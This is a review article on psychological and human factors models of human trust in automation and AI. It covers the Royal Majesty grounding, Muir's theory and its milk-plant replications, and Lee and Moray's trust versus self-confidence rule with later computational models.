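# Psychological and human factors models of trust in automation and AI

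## What trust and reliance mean in this research

Since the 1980s, researchers in psychology and human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with technical systems, have tried to explain why people trust machines and how that trust affects whether they use a machine, stop checking it or refuse to use it. They first studied the operators of industrial plants, then pilots, drivers and the users of AI systems. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as a ship's autopilot or a program that recommends a diagnosis.

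Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of the field, opens with failures of two opposite kinds. One is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. On 10 June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), found that the GPS receiver's antenna cable had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the wrong positions. Nobody noticed for more than 34 hours, according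 to the report (Lee and See give 24).

The officers had plenty of chances to notice. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation system was working, but the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing it with the GPS. On the last evening the lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from that route, and the second officer did nothing. He also told the master he had sighted a buoy when he had not, because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, together with poor training, faults in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. It also thought the officers might have given up the old practice of using two independent sources because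 the GPS had worked well for three and a half years.

Lee and See take their opposite case from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerized workplaces, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a similar refusal at a bank that installed a system for routine credit calculations. Six months later, none of the department's twenty analysts had used it. The analyst Zuboff quotes objected to letting a machine do the thinking and did not complain that the system made mistakes. This suggests that people can refuse a system for reasons that have little to do with whether they trust its output.

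Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave these failures their usual names, misuse and disuse, in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, often because the user does not know that an assumption behind it no longer holds. Disuse is rejecting automation when one should rely on it. In both definitions, reliance means the behaviour of using a system or following its output. Researchers often treat reliance as all or nothing, but Lee and See admit that this is a simplification, since real automation has many modes and people can rely on it to different degrees.

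Much of the early research concerns supervisory control, in which an automatic controller runs a process while a person watches it, decides whether to leave it on, and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) saw an irony in the jobs this leaves to people. A designer may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible, then expect the same operator to step in under abnormal conditions. A supervisor seldom understands the whole system and cannot check everything it does. Lee and See consider trust important here because people must decide whether to rely on something they cannot fully understand.

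### Attitude, willingness and act

Researchers have used "trust" to mean an expectation, a feeling, a readiness to act and the act itself. Lee and See sort these uses with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On the Royal Majesty, the crew's belief was that the GPS was more accurate than the other instruments. Their attitude was confidence in it, their intention was to navigate by it, and their behaviour was plotting its coordinates every hour.

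Lee and See place trust at the second link. They define it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Trustworthiness is a property of the other side: the qualities of a person or system that make trust in it deserved. What the user believes about those qualities is perceived trustworthiness, and it can be wrong. (How closely trust matches what the system can do is its calibration.)

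In 1995, the organizational researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman had placed trust one step later in that sequence. They defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) call this definition and the previous one the two that researchers on trust in AI cite most often, and they blame much of the confusion in the field on the use of one word for both.

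A questionnaire can measure trust as an attitude ("To what degree do you trust the AI?") or as a willingness ("Would you let the AI decide this if you had no way to check it?"). Two people who think equally well of a system may still answer the second question differently, because one of them has more to lose or could do the job better by hand. A researcher who compared one group's attitude with another group's willingness might then report a difference in trust when the groups differ only in what they have at stake.

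Researchers disagree about where risk enters. Wisniewski and colleagues hold that people form a willingness by weighing their attitude against the perceived risk. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, read Mayer, Davis and Schoorman differently, with willingness coming first and risk then affecting whether the person acts on it. The original wording favours Kohn and colleagues, since Mayer, Davis and Schoorman compare trust with perceived risk to predict whether someone will take the risk. On either reading, a person can have a strong attitude and still not act on it.

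People can trust a system without relying on it. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who sincerely says that the navigation system is good at finding the best route in rush hour, but then stays on the usual road. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it.

People can rely on a system they don't trust. Zuboff describes Linda Winthrop, a data analyst at a large bank, who had little or no trust in the central computer system but had to get most of her information from it. The system sometimes corrupted or lost her data, and even when it ran smoothly she doubted that it was doing the right calculations. She therefore kept parallel records and reworked most of the figures by hand, which nearly doubled the time a report took. She relied on the system for data because her job gave her no alternative,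 but she avoided relying on its calculations where she could. Judging her trust by how often she used the system would have overstated it.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from what people say, what they do and how their bodies react. Kohn and colleagues list sixteen kinds of self-report, nine kinds of behavioural measure and four kinds of physiological measure.

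Rating scales are the most common measure of trust. In experiments that began in 1992, Lee and Moray asked operators of a simulated plant how much they trusted the automatic controller of a steam pump. The most widely used published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist from 2000 by Jian and colleagues, with statements about reliability, integrity and deception. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers more often write a question or two of their own. This makes studies hard to compare. Ratings also miss changes in trust during a task, because the researcher must either interrupt the task to collect them or wait until the end and depend on the participant's memory. Many questionnaires also mix questions about the system's qualities with questions about trust, so the total score may largely measure perceived trustworthiness.

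Researchers can study trust without interrupting the task by recording when people switch between manual and automatic control. But these choices depend on more than trust. An overloaded operator may leave a doubtful system running because there is no time to do anything else. A skilled operator may switch off a system that she thinks is good. Poor training can also lead people to rely on a system without trusting it.

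Monitoring is a subtler sign of trust. People who trust a system tend to look at it and double-check its output less often, and eye trackers can record this within milliseconds. But it is hard to know what a look means. The officers of the Royal Majesty looked at the GPS receiver every hour to copy down the coordinates, but did not take in the two abbreviations on the same display. A researcher using an eye tracker would have counted those glances as monitoring and inferred low trust, although the officers trusted the receiver far too much.

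The best measure of reliance on decision aids, including AI systems, is whether people follow the advice. Simple agreement is a poor measure because a person may agree with the aid by coincidence. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had participants judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, showed them an automated recommendation and let them change their answer. They therefore measured reliance as the proportion of disagreements in which the participant switched to the aid's answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct for one group and worsened from 100% to 50% for the other. The analysis covered 80 people, who rated their trust every ten trials.

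Rated trust did not change in either group. Switching followed the aid's reliability, rising in one group and falling in the other, but only the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change when trust does not. However, part of this result may come from how switching is scored. A highly accurate aid contradicts people mainly when they are wrong, probably on the images they felt least sure about, whereas a poor aid also contradicts them when they are right. People could therefore switch more often with a good aid without noticing that it was good.

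Results from other studies comparing trust ratings with behaviour are mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one earlier study that found a strong relationship between the two and several that found wide gaps. In one of the studies that found a gap, Schmitt and colleagues gave people a conversational bot to help with comprehension questions. What participants said differed so much from what they did that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

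Skin conductance and heart rate, two physiological measures, respond to stress and workload of every kind, and Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as a main measure of trust. They recommend combining behavioural measures with ratings, which few researchers do.

### The statistics in brief

Tests of the models often report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship between them. They also report variance explained, R², which is the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictors account for. With a single predictor, R² equals r squared. For example, Lee and See cite a comparison of countries in which social trust accounted for over 64% of the variance in internet adoption, which means a correlation of about 0.8 if trust was the only predictor. Richer countries may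 have more of both, so this doesn't show that trust spread the internet.

The standardized difference d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If one group's trust ratings average 60 out of 100, another's average 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

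Factor analysis is a method for finding out how many different things a questionnaire measures. It looks for sets of questions whose answers vary together and treats each set as the sign of one underlying quality, or factor. A question's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Jian's checklist treats distrust as the opposite end of trust, but Kohn and colleagues report research in which questions about trust and distrust load on separate factors. If so, a person can feel both about the same machine. However, negatively worded questions also tend to cluster because of their wording, so the separate factors may not reflect separate attitudes.

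The main models and lines of work, in order of date:

- 1987: Bonnie Muir's theory of trust in machines, which she built from theories of trust between people
- 1992: Lee and Moray's work on how trust and self-confidence together predict the use of automation
- 1995: Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's organizational model, with its three perceived qualities of ability, benevolence and integrity
- 2003: versions of the technology acceptance model, which predicts the intention to use a technology from its perceived usefulness and ease of use, with trust added
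- 2004: Lee and See's model of performance, process and purpose
- 2011: models of the causes of trust from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies
- 2015: Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's three layers of dispositional, situational and learned trust
- More recently: the distinction between cognitive and affective trust, applied to humanlike and conversational AI

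## Muir's theory of trust in machines and its tests, from 1987

In 1987 Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in Neville Moray's research group at the University of Toronto, published a theory of how people come to trust machines, followed by a fuller version in 1994. Engineers had already proposed that trust affects how people supervise automatic systems, but Muir wanted to explain what this trust consists of and how it grows. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (EUROCONTROL, 2003), a review for air traffic control, dates experimental research on the subject from her doctoral work.

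### The parts of trust and the order of its growth

Muir took the parts of trust from the sociologist Bernard Barber and the stages of its growth from three psychologists who studied couples. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes both sources. (This is not the Lee of Lee and See.)

Barber argued in 1983 that trust consists of three kinds of expectation. The most general is persistence, the expectation that nature and the moral order will go on as they have. Technical competence is the expectation that people will perform their role well, as patients expect a surgeon to operate skilfully. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that people will put another's interests before their own when their duty requires it. A skilled surgeon could still recommend an operation mainly for the fee, so a patient may have good reason to expect competence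 but not responsibility.

John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed in 1985 that trust between partners grows in three steps. The first is predictability, which comes from seeing the other behave consistently. The second is dependability, when people base their trust on what they have concluded about their partner's character. The last is faith, the confidence that the partner will go on caring in situations for which the past offers no evidence. The researchers' questionnaire includes items on whether a partner behaves consistently (predictability), keeps promises (dependability) and makes one feel secure in facing new situations (faith).

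The sequence Muir borrowed had much less evidence behind it than the three qualities themselves. Rempel and colleagues surveyed established couples, so they could test whether the qualities were distinct but could not watch them appear one after another. *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, a survey of 605 people that found the same three factors, has the same limit.

To apply these ideas to machines, Muir crossed Barber's expectations with the three stages. Her grid, with the wording shortened and "the machine" standing for whatever a person trusts, looks like this:

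| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (moral order) | People and computers act decently | They are decent by nature | They will go on being decent |
| Technical competence | The machine's behaviour is predictable | The machine has a dependable nature | The machine will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine consistently behaves responsibly | The machine has a responsible nature | The machine will go on being responsible |

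An operator who supervises an automatic pump may first notice that it delivers the same flow whenever she gives it the same setting (predictability). After some weeks, she may regard it as a good pump and stop thinking about particular settings (dependability). Finally, she may expect it to cope with a plant fault that she has never seen (faith). Muir thought faith would also depend on whether operators considered the software that sets the machine's goals appropriate and flexible, which is the closest her theory comes to giving a machine motives.

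Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in the order Rempel and colleagues had proposed for couples, from predictability to dependability to faith. But the dependability and faith columns of her table are hard to tell apart. In the competence row, the faith entry repeats the dependability entry in the future tense, and an operator who agrees with one will nearly always agree with the other.

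### The milk plant

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested the theory in two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurization plant. In the version that Jieun Lee later reprogrammed, raw milk enters a main vat and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius has been pasteurized and goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk has burned and goes to waste. The operator has to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry.

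Operators set the heating by hand, but they could switch the pump between manual and automatic control at any time. In manual mode, they typed in a target flow rate. In automatic mode, the pump matched its rate to the flow of milk into the plant. The experimenters recorded how long operators spent in each mode.

The experimenters then separately varied the reliability of the pump's control, meaning its response to a target, and its display, which showed the flow rate. Each could be accurate, constantly 10% too high, or randomly wrong. This gave nine plants, and every operator ran all nine. For example, if an operator asked for 20 litres a second from a pump with both constant errors, it delivered 22 and displayed 24.2. The random control error was much smaller than the constant one. In the reprogrammed version, its standard deviation was 2% of the target, so a request for 20 litres a second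 usually produced between 19.2 and 20.8.

After a run, operators rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line. They rated its competence (whether it performed its function properly and produced the requested flow), its predictability (whether they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment) and their faith in it (whether it would cope with other states of the system in the future). For dependability, they answered the question "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" They also answered "To what extent do you trust the pump?" Muir and Moray treated that answer as overall trust and looked for the ratings that best predicted it.

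According to Jieun Lee, the original participants were six male engineering students. They trained for seven sessions, had to reach a score of 80%, and earned a bonus for good performance.

### Competence first, and the order reversed

Competence was the main basis of the operators' trust. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. For example, operators lost some trust in a pump that delivered exactly the right flow but displayed the wrong figure. Random errors reduced trust more than constant ones, whether they were in the pump's control or its display. This makes sense if operators care about consistency, since someone who knows that a pump always runs 10% fast can set it lower.

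When the pump's display was poor, operators also trusted its control less, even though the control was working properly. This distrust did not spread to a separate automatic component of the same plant or to other plants. EUROCONTROL's review warns that such distrust could lead people to override good decisions and monitor a system more than necessary.

Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it, and the correlation between trust and use was high. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. According to EUROCONTROL's review, Moray later argued that it is rational to check a highly reliable system less often, and that even perfectly judged checking will miss some faults. He and two colleagues therefore reserved the word "complacent" for people who check less often than the best strategy requires.

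The result that made the study famous went against Muir's prediction. Muir and Moray examined which rating best predicted overall trust at several points, from the first training session to a late run with an accurate pump. They expected the best predictor to be predictability at first and faith at the end, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* (2018) notes that the results suggested the opposite order. Faith was the best predictor at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability.

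This order is plausible in hindsight, because a new operator has seen too little of a machine to know whether it is consistent, so early trust must rest on something else. Lee and See later argued that the order depends on what information people have about the machine. The rating that best predicts trust is not necessarily the highest, since the analysis compares operators at one moment to find which rating best separates those who trust the pump more from those who trust it less. All of the operators could have had little faith in the pump when faith was the best predictor.

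### The replications

Researchers cited the reversed order for more than two decades before anyone repeated the experiment. Jieun Lee and colleagues reprogrammed the plant, ran the experiment with students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and published the results in 2021. According to Jieun Lee's thesis, twelve male students trained for at least eight sessions each and then ran the nine plants four times. Three lost control of the main vat and crashed the plant, which left nine students for the analysis.

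Dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage. Dependability alone accounted for 86% to 92% of the variance, and faith alone for 26% to 69%. These results fit neither Muir's prediction nor the order that she and Moray reported.

One possible explanation was that the original operators, unlike most people, were engineers. Long, Lee and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments with the same plant, the second with engineering students, for *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022). In both experiments, dependability best predicted trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. Long and colleagues concluded that neither of the two earlier orders was right.

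Jieun Lee's thesis also reports an experiment with twelve engineering students, six of them women. The thesis draws partly on the work with Long, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence. Two of the students crashed the plant. The students had less training than the 2021 group, on average 4.5 free-choice sessions, and ran each plant once. The table shows how much of the variance in overall trust each rating explained on its own (R²) in the two groups.

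| Stage | 2021 group: predictability | 2021 group: dependability | 2021 group: faith | Engineering students: predictability | Engineering students: dependability | Engineering students: faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use of automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
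| Plant with accurate pump | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Among the engineering students, faith overtook dependability at the end of training and then fell back. Jieun Lee suggests that people may develop faith once they feel they understand the whole plant. But a swing of this size in such a small group could also be due to chance.

Jieun Lee also tried the same ratings on a larger group of 56 drivers in a simulator with partly automated driving. Half received detailed instructions about the system and half a general description. Dependability was again the most important predictor of trust, although it was often tied for first. Just after the instructions, all three ratings predicted trust among drivers given the details, while all except predictability did so among the others. This supports the view that people need information about how a machine behaves before its predictability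 can affect their trust.

### What nine operators can show

Samples of six, nine or ten people give very rough estimates. In a group of nine, a correlation of 0.95 (an R² of 0.90) is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.99. A correlation of 0.67, roughly that between faith and trust when the 2021 group first used the automatic pump, is compatible with anything from close to zero to 0.92. These ranges overlap, so the ratings might well have ranked differently with another nine students. The same doubt applies to the original experiment, which had only six people.

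Jieun Lee calculated in advance that ten participants would give a better than 80% chance of detecting the early link between faith and trust, if the link was as strong as Muir and Moray had found. The crashes then reduced the group to nine. The assumed strength was also generous. Muir and Moray had six participants, and in a group that small only a correlation above about 0.8 is statistically significant, so any link that reaches significance is likely to look stronger than it is.

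The ratings also overlap. Researchers in this tradition choose between them with stepwise regression, which picks the strongest predictor and then adds another only if it clearly improves the prediction. When two ratings are nearly interchangeable, a tiny difference determines which one is selected, and the other may appear to have no effect. In the 2021 group, predictability and dependability overlapped enough at two of the four stages to make estimates of their separate effects unreliable, so Jieun Lee analysed them separately. On the plant with the accurate pump, predictability and faith together accounted for 76% of the variance in trust, not very far below the figure of about 90% for dependability alone.

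Dependability may have best predicted overall trust because its question was closest in meaning to the question about trust. Asking whether people can count on a pump to do its job is almost the same as asking whether they trust it. The questions on predictability and faith are about something more specific, the next moment or future conditions, so their answers can differ more from overall trust. The larger sample of drivers doesn't remove this problem, because the drivers answered adapted versions of the same questions.

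The original order may still have been correct for its time and place. Jieun Lee points out that automation was much less familiar in the 1980s, that Canadian and Japanese students may differ in how readily they trust, and that the reprogrammed pump ran at 20 litres a second where the original display showed 80, which may have made errors harder to notice. The Japanese students also received no bonus. Because all of these changed at once, no one can say which mattered, or whether any did. In Jieun Lee's reading, a study of professional rail operators by Balfe and colleagues gives predictability a larger role than the student experiments do. People who work with real trains cannot ignore small errors as easily as students in a simulation can.

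### What remains of the theory

FORRT, a project that keeps an online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 study as a failed replication of Muir and Moray. This is fair for the order of the three stages, and nobody has since found good evidence for either Muir's sequence or its reverse. Other results from 1996 were better supported.

The best-supported claim is that people lose trust when a machine looks faulty, even if its output is fine. In the 2021 group, a random display error did not significantly reduce performance, but average trust was 75 out of 100 with that error and 83 with an accurate display. The engineering students' averages were almost the same, at 75 and 84. The constant control error reduced performance in both groups but had no significant effect on overall trust. The operators judged the pump more by its display than by how much milk it helped them produce.

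The engineering students also trusted the pump's control less when its display was randomly wrong (69 against 81), which agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads within a component. But Muir and Moray may have been wrong to interpret this as spreading distrust. In interviews after the 2021 experiment, nine of the twelve participants said they had noticed errors but could not explain how display errors differed from control errors. When the figure on a screen jumps about, the pump itself may be at fault, so someone who can't tell which is wrong has good reason to doubt both the display and the control.

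The importance of competence is less certain. In the 2021 group, ratings of responsibility predicted trust better than ratings of competence in eight of the nine plants, the opposite of what Muir and Moray had found. But the two ratings correlated at 0.79 overall and as high as 0.97 in one plant. The responsibility question was whether the pump did the task it was designed for and kept the volume of the system steady. This is another way of asking about competence and has little to do with Barber's idea of putting someone else's interests first. None of the plant experiments tested whether people expect anything like fiduciary responsibility from a machine.

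The link between trust and use has weakened most. Muir and Moray reported a high correlation, but it was 0.31 in the 2021 group and 0.09 among the engineering students, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Three of the nine operators in the 2021 group ran the pump only by hand and three ran it only automatically, so their use of the automatic mode could not vary with their trust from one plant to the next. Participants used the automatic mode 12% of the time in the original experiment, 64% in the 2021 group and 27% among the engineering students. Several of the 2021 participants said they found the plant difficult to run by hand and expected a better score from the automatic pump, so their choice depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine.

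## How trust and self-confidence together predict automation use, from 1992

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their self-confidence, their belief in their ability to do the task without it. They claimed that operators tend to use the automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and to work by hand when it is lower.

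Trust alone predicts automation use poorly. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they used or followed it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variance. The two values from Muir and Moray's experiments were 0.71 and −0.16. Three values from Lee and Moray's 1992 study, each based on 18 operators, ranged from −0.17 to −0.23, which can't be distinguished from zero in such a small group. These correlations compare different people, so an operator could still use a machine more at times when she trusts it more. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out.

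### How slowly trust changes

Lee and Moray used a plant much like Muir's, except that it pasteurized orange juice. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, operators completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. The ratings could be predicted from whether a fault had occurred and how well the plant had performed, measured as total output divided by total input.

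In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation that reports four of these experiments, Lee (1992) found that brief and continuous faults both affected trust gradually over several trials. Trust kept falling for a while after a fault appeared and took time to recover after it ended. Researchers call this the inertia of trust.

A prediction from the current trial alone would miss this delay, so Lee and Moray added the previous trial to their equation:

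T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t − 1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + a(t)

Here T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F is the fault and t is the trial number. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the three φ terms set how much the previous trial affects the current one, and a(t) is random variation. If φ₁ is 0.5, for example, half of a loss of trust carries over to the next trial and a quarter to the one after that, apart from any new effects of performance or faults.

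Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why these influences should be added together. It also requires measures of performance and faults. Both are available for a juice plant, but for many other systems a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a fault.

### From trust to use

Lee's second experiment added self-confidence and tried to predict how much operators used each of the plant's three automatic controllers. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation in this form:

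use now = φ × use last time + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + random variation

The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. These figures are high for human behaviour, partly because the model included past use and a bias term as well as the difference between trust and self-confidence. People who use a controller on one trial tend to use it on the next, whatever their reasons, so past use predicts present use well. The bias term captures each operator's lasting preference for manual or automatic control, so the model can fit two operators who give the same ratings but behave differently.

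The third experiment gave some support to the bias term. The model again described operators' use of the controllers under different fault conditions, and the biases it estimated corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, Lee recorded what information operators looked at and found that they monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it.

### Gao and Lee's equations

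Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, tried to model how a person arrives at a decision, which an equation fitted to past behaviour doesn't explain. They started from a theory by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, in which a person's preference shifts as attention moves between possible outcomes, until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. The original theory covers single decisions, but in a plant each decision affects what the operator sees next, and therefore the next decision.

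In Gao and Lee's model, an operator has a belief, B, about how capable the automation is. Trust moves towards that belief by a fixed fraction, s, at each step:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise

Self-confidence follows the same equation, with the operator's belief about their own manual ability in place of B. A small s means strong inertia. The noise stands for anything else that makes trust fluctuate, such as a lapse of attention.

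An operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using the automation switches to manual control only when this difference falls below −θ, where θ is a threshold, and switches back only when it rises above +θ. Between those values, operators stay in whichever mode they are already using.

Suppose that s is 0.2, trust starts at 0.9 and self-confidence stays at 0.7. A fault then lowers the operator's belief in the automation to 0.5, where it remains. Without noise, the equation gives these values:

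| Step | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.664 | −0.036 |
| 5 | 0.631 | −0.069 |
| 6 | 0.605 | −0.095 |
| 7 | 0.584 | −0.116 |

The operator believes from the first step that the automation is worse than she is, but her trust doesn't drop below her self-confidence until step 4. With a threshold of 0.1, she takes over at step 7. If the automation is then repaired and she sees at once that its capability is back to 0.9, her trust overtakes her self-confidence after three more steps. She still works by hand until the sixth step after the repair, when trust minus self-confidence passes +0.1.

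Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran another simulated juice plant, some hearing sounds linked to the plant's state and others hearing unrelated noise. Faults affected the automatic control at some times and the manual control at others. Participants usually spent a whole four-minute trial in one mode, so the model needs a threshold. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how participants divided their time between the modes. Its predictions of average trust correlated with their ratings at 0.73 to 0.90.

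This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gao and Lee chose several of the model's settings by searching for values that fitted the same data. Their checks also suggest some parts of the model matter much more than others. In the condition with the 79% fit, removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6%, while setting s to 1, which removes the inertia of trust, reduced it only to 77%. This second version still had some inertia, because beliefs in the model also change gradually. Since it fitted almost as well, the experiment can't show whether trust itself is slow to change or only the beliefs behind it.

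The model does reproduce one pattern from the earlier experiments, the S-shaped relation between automation use and the difference between trust and self-confidence. On the curve Gao and Lee fitted to their simulated operators, the chance of using the automation is about 11% when trust is 0.5 below self-confidence, 61% when they are equal and 95% when trust is 0.5 above. The chance is above 50% when they are equal because the simulated operators began with a bias towards automation.

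### Why distrust can lock in

An operator who has switched off a machine may be unable to tell that it has improved. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose capability people can always see from automation whose capability they can see only while using it. An air traffic controller can watch how well a radar is working even when she ignores its information, but people have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works.

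Their equation for beliefs therefore has two forms. When the operator can see how the automation is doing, her belief moves towards its true capability, and moves faster if the display is clear. When she can't, her belief drifts back towards its starting value. In the version fitted to the juice plant, this drift closed one fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step.

This makes a large difference to the operator who took over at step 7. If she can see that the repaired automation is working, she returns to it after six steps. If she can't, and her original belief was 0.9, she returns after 73 steps. If her original belief was only 0.6, her trust never rises above 0.6, but she needs trust above 0.8 to switch back. Without noise, she would work by hand forever, even though the automation does the job better.

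Gao and Lee think this may explain why earlier studies disagreed about recovery. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust didn't recover fully after a faulty pump controller improved. In experiments by Victor Riley and by Parasuraman and colleagues, people went back to the automation without delay. Gao and Lee's simulations produce both patterns if people could see the pump controller's capability only while using it, but could always see the capability of the systems in the other experiments. However, the studies also differed in other ways, and Gao and Lee didn't run an experiment that changed only what people could see.

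The drift back to an old belief is the least convincing part of the model. It implies that people regain trust in a machine by gradually forgetting why they lost it. Someone who remembers the fault clearly might never regain that trust. Others might turn the machine on for a minute to see whether it works, which happens in the model only through random noise. The data aren't enough to decide whether trust returns by gradual drift, because replacing the drift with an immediate return to the original belief barely changed the fit.

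The same process can keep people dependent on automation. An operator who never works by hand doesn't learn how well she could do the job, so low self-confidence can last as long as distrust can. In the simulations of the juice plant, a low initial belief in one's own ability affected use much more than a low initial belief in the automation. Every trial started in automatic mode, so operators always saw how well the automation performed, but they saw their own performance only if they took over.

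### Later tests of the rule

Patton tested the rule on about 150 students, many more than in the original experiments. The students matched package codes in a simulated warehouse while watching for full trucks to dispatch. An automated alert with 86% reliability could tell them when a truck was full. After trying the task with and without the alert, they twice chose whether to have it on for the next block of trials.

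Students who never turned on the alert had much more self-confidence relative to their trust than those who turned it on once, and the gap was smallest among those who turned it on both times. This supports the rule as a tendency, but students did not switch at the point where the two ratings were equal. On average, they rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on a ten-point scale, yet between 55% and 60% turned on the alert at each choice. A 6 for trust may not mean the same amount of confidence as a 6 for self-confidence, so equal ratings need not mark the point where people switch. Patton also collected the ratings after the choices, so some students may have reported more trust because they had just chosen the alert.

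Students who first did the task by hand were more likely to later turn on the alert than those who started with it. The two groups had almost the same difference between trust and self-confidence, so the rule can't explain this. Patton suggests that doing the task by hand first made the benefit of the alert more obvious.

Williams and colleagues tested the rule with an online game in which 340 participants steered a penguin around obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to turn on an assistant, which made the penguin respond more or less strongly to the mouse. Afterwards they rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers changed the strength of the assistance after the fifth round to shift both ratings.

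Players with high trust used the assistant often, and those with low trust used it less. Among players with low trust, those with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use it than those with high self-confidence. Both results fit the rule. But players with high trust and high self-confidence also used the assistant often, even though Williams and colleagues had expected their self-confidence to make them use it less.

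Trust and self-confidence also tended to rise together. After allowing for the player's performance and whether the assistant was on, 100 extra points of self-confidence went with about 34 extra points of trust. Williams and colleagues therefore built a model that treats each as either high or low, instead of subtracting one from the other. Each of the four combinations has its own probability of reliance. The probability that a player moves from one combination to another depends on the current combination, the level of assistance and whether the player's performance has just improved. The researchers report that the trained model also showed that a simple comparison of trust and self-confidence doesn't predict reliance in every case.

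The players who were high in both trust and self-confidence are only a mild problem for Lee and Moray's account. Williams and colleagues counted a rating as high if it was above the median for all players, so a player who was high in both could still have trusted the assistant more than herself. The assistant also never took over the steering, so a skilled player of the penguin game could benefit from both the assistant and her own skill. In the juice plant, an operator who used an automatic controller stopped doing that part of the job, which gave a skilled operator a reason to switch it off.

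Studies that vary the automation's reliability have given mixed results. Patton cites one experiment in which people used a route planner more when it was more reliable, and several others in which reliability did not affect how much automation people chose. The rule can explain both results, because greater reliability may increase a person's trust without raising it above their self-confidence. Trust ratings then rise, but the person keeps working by hand.

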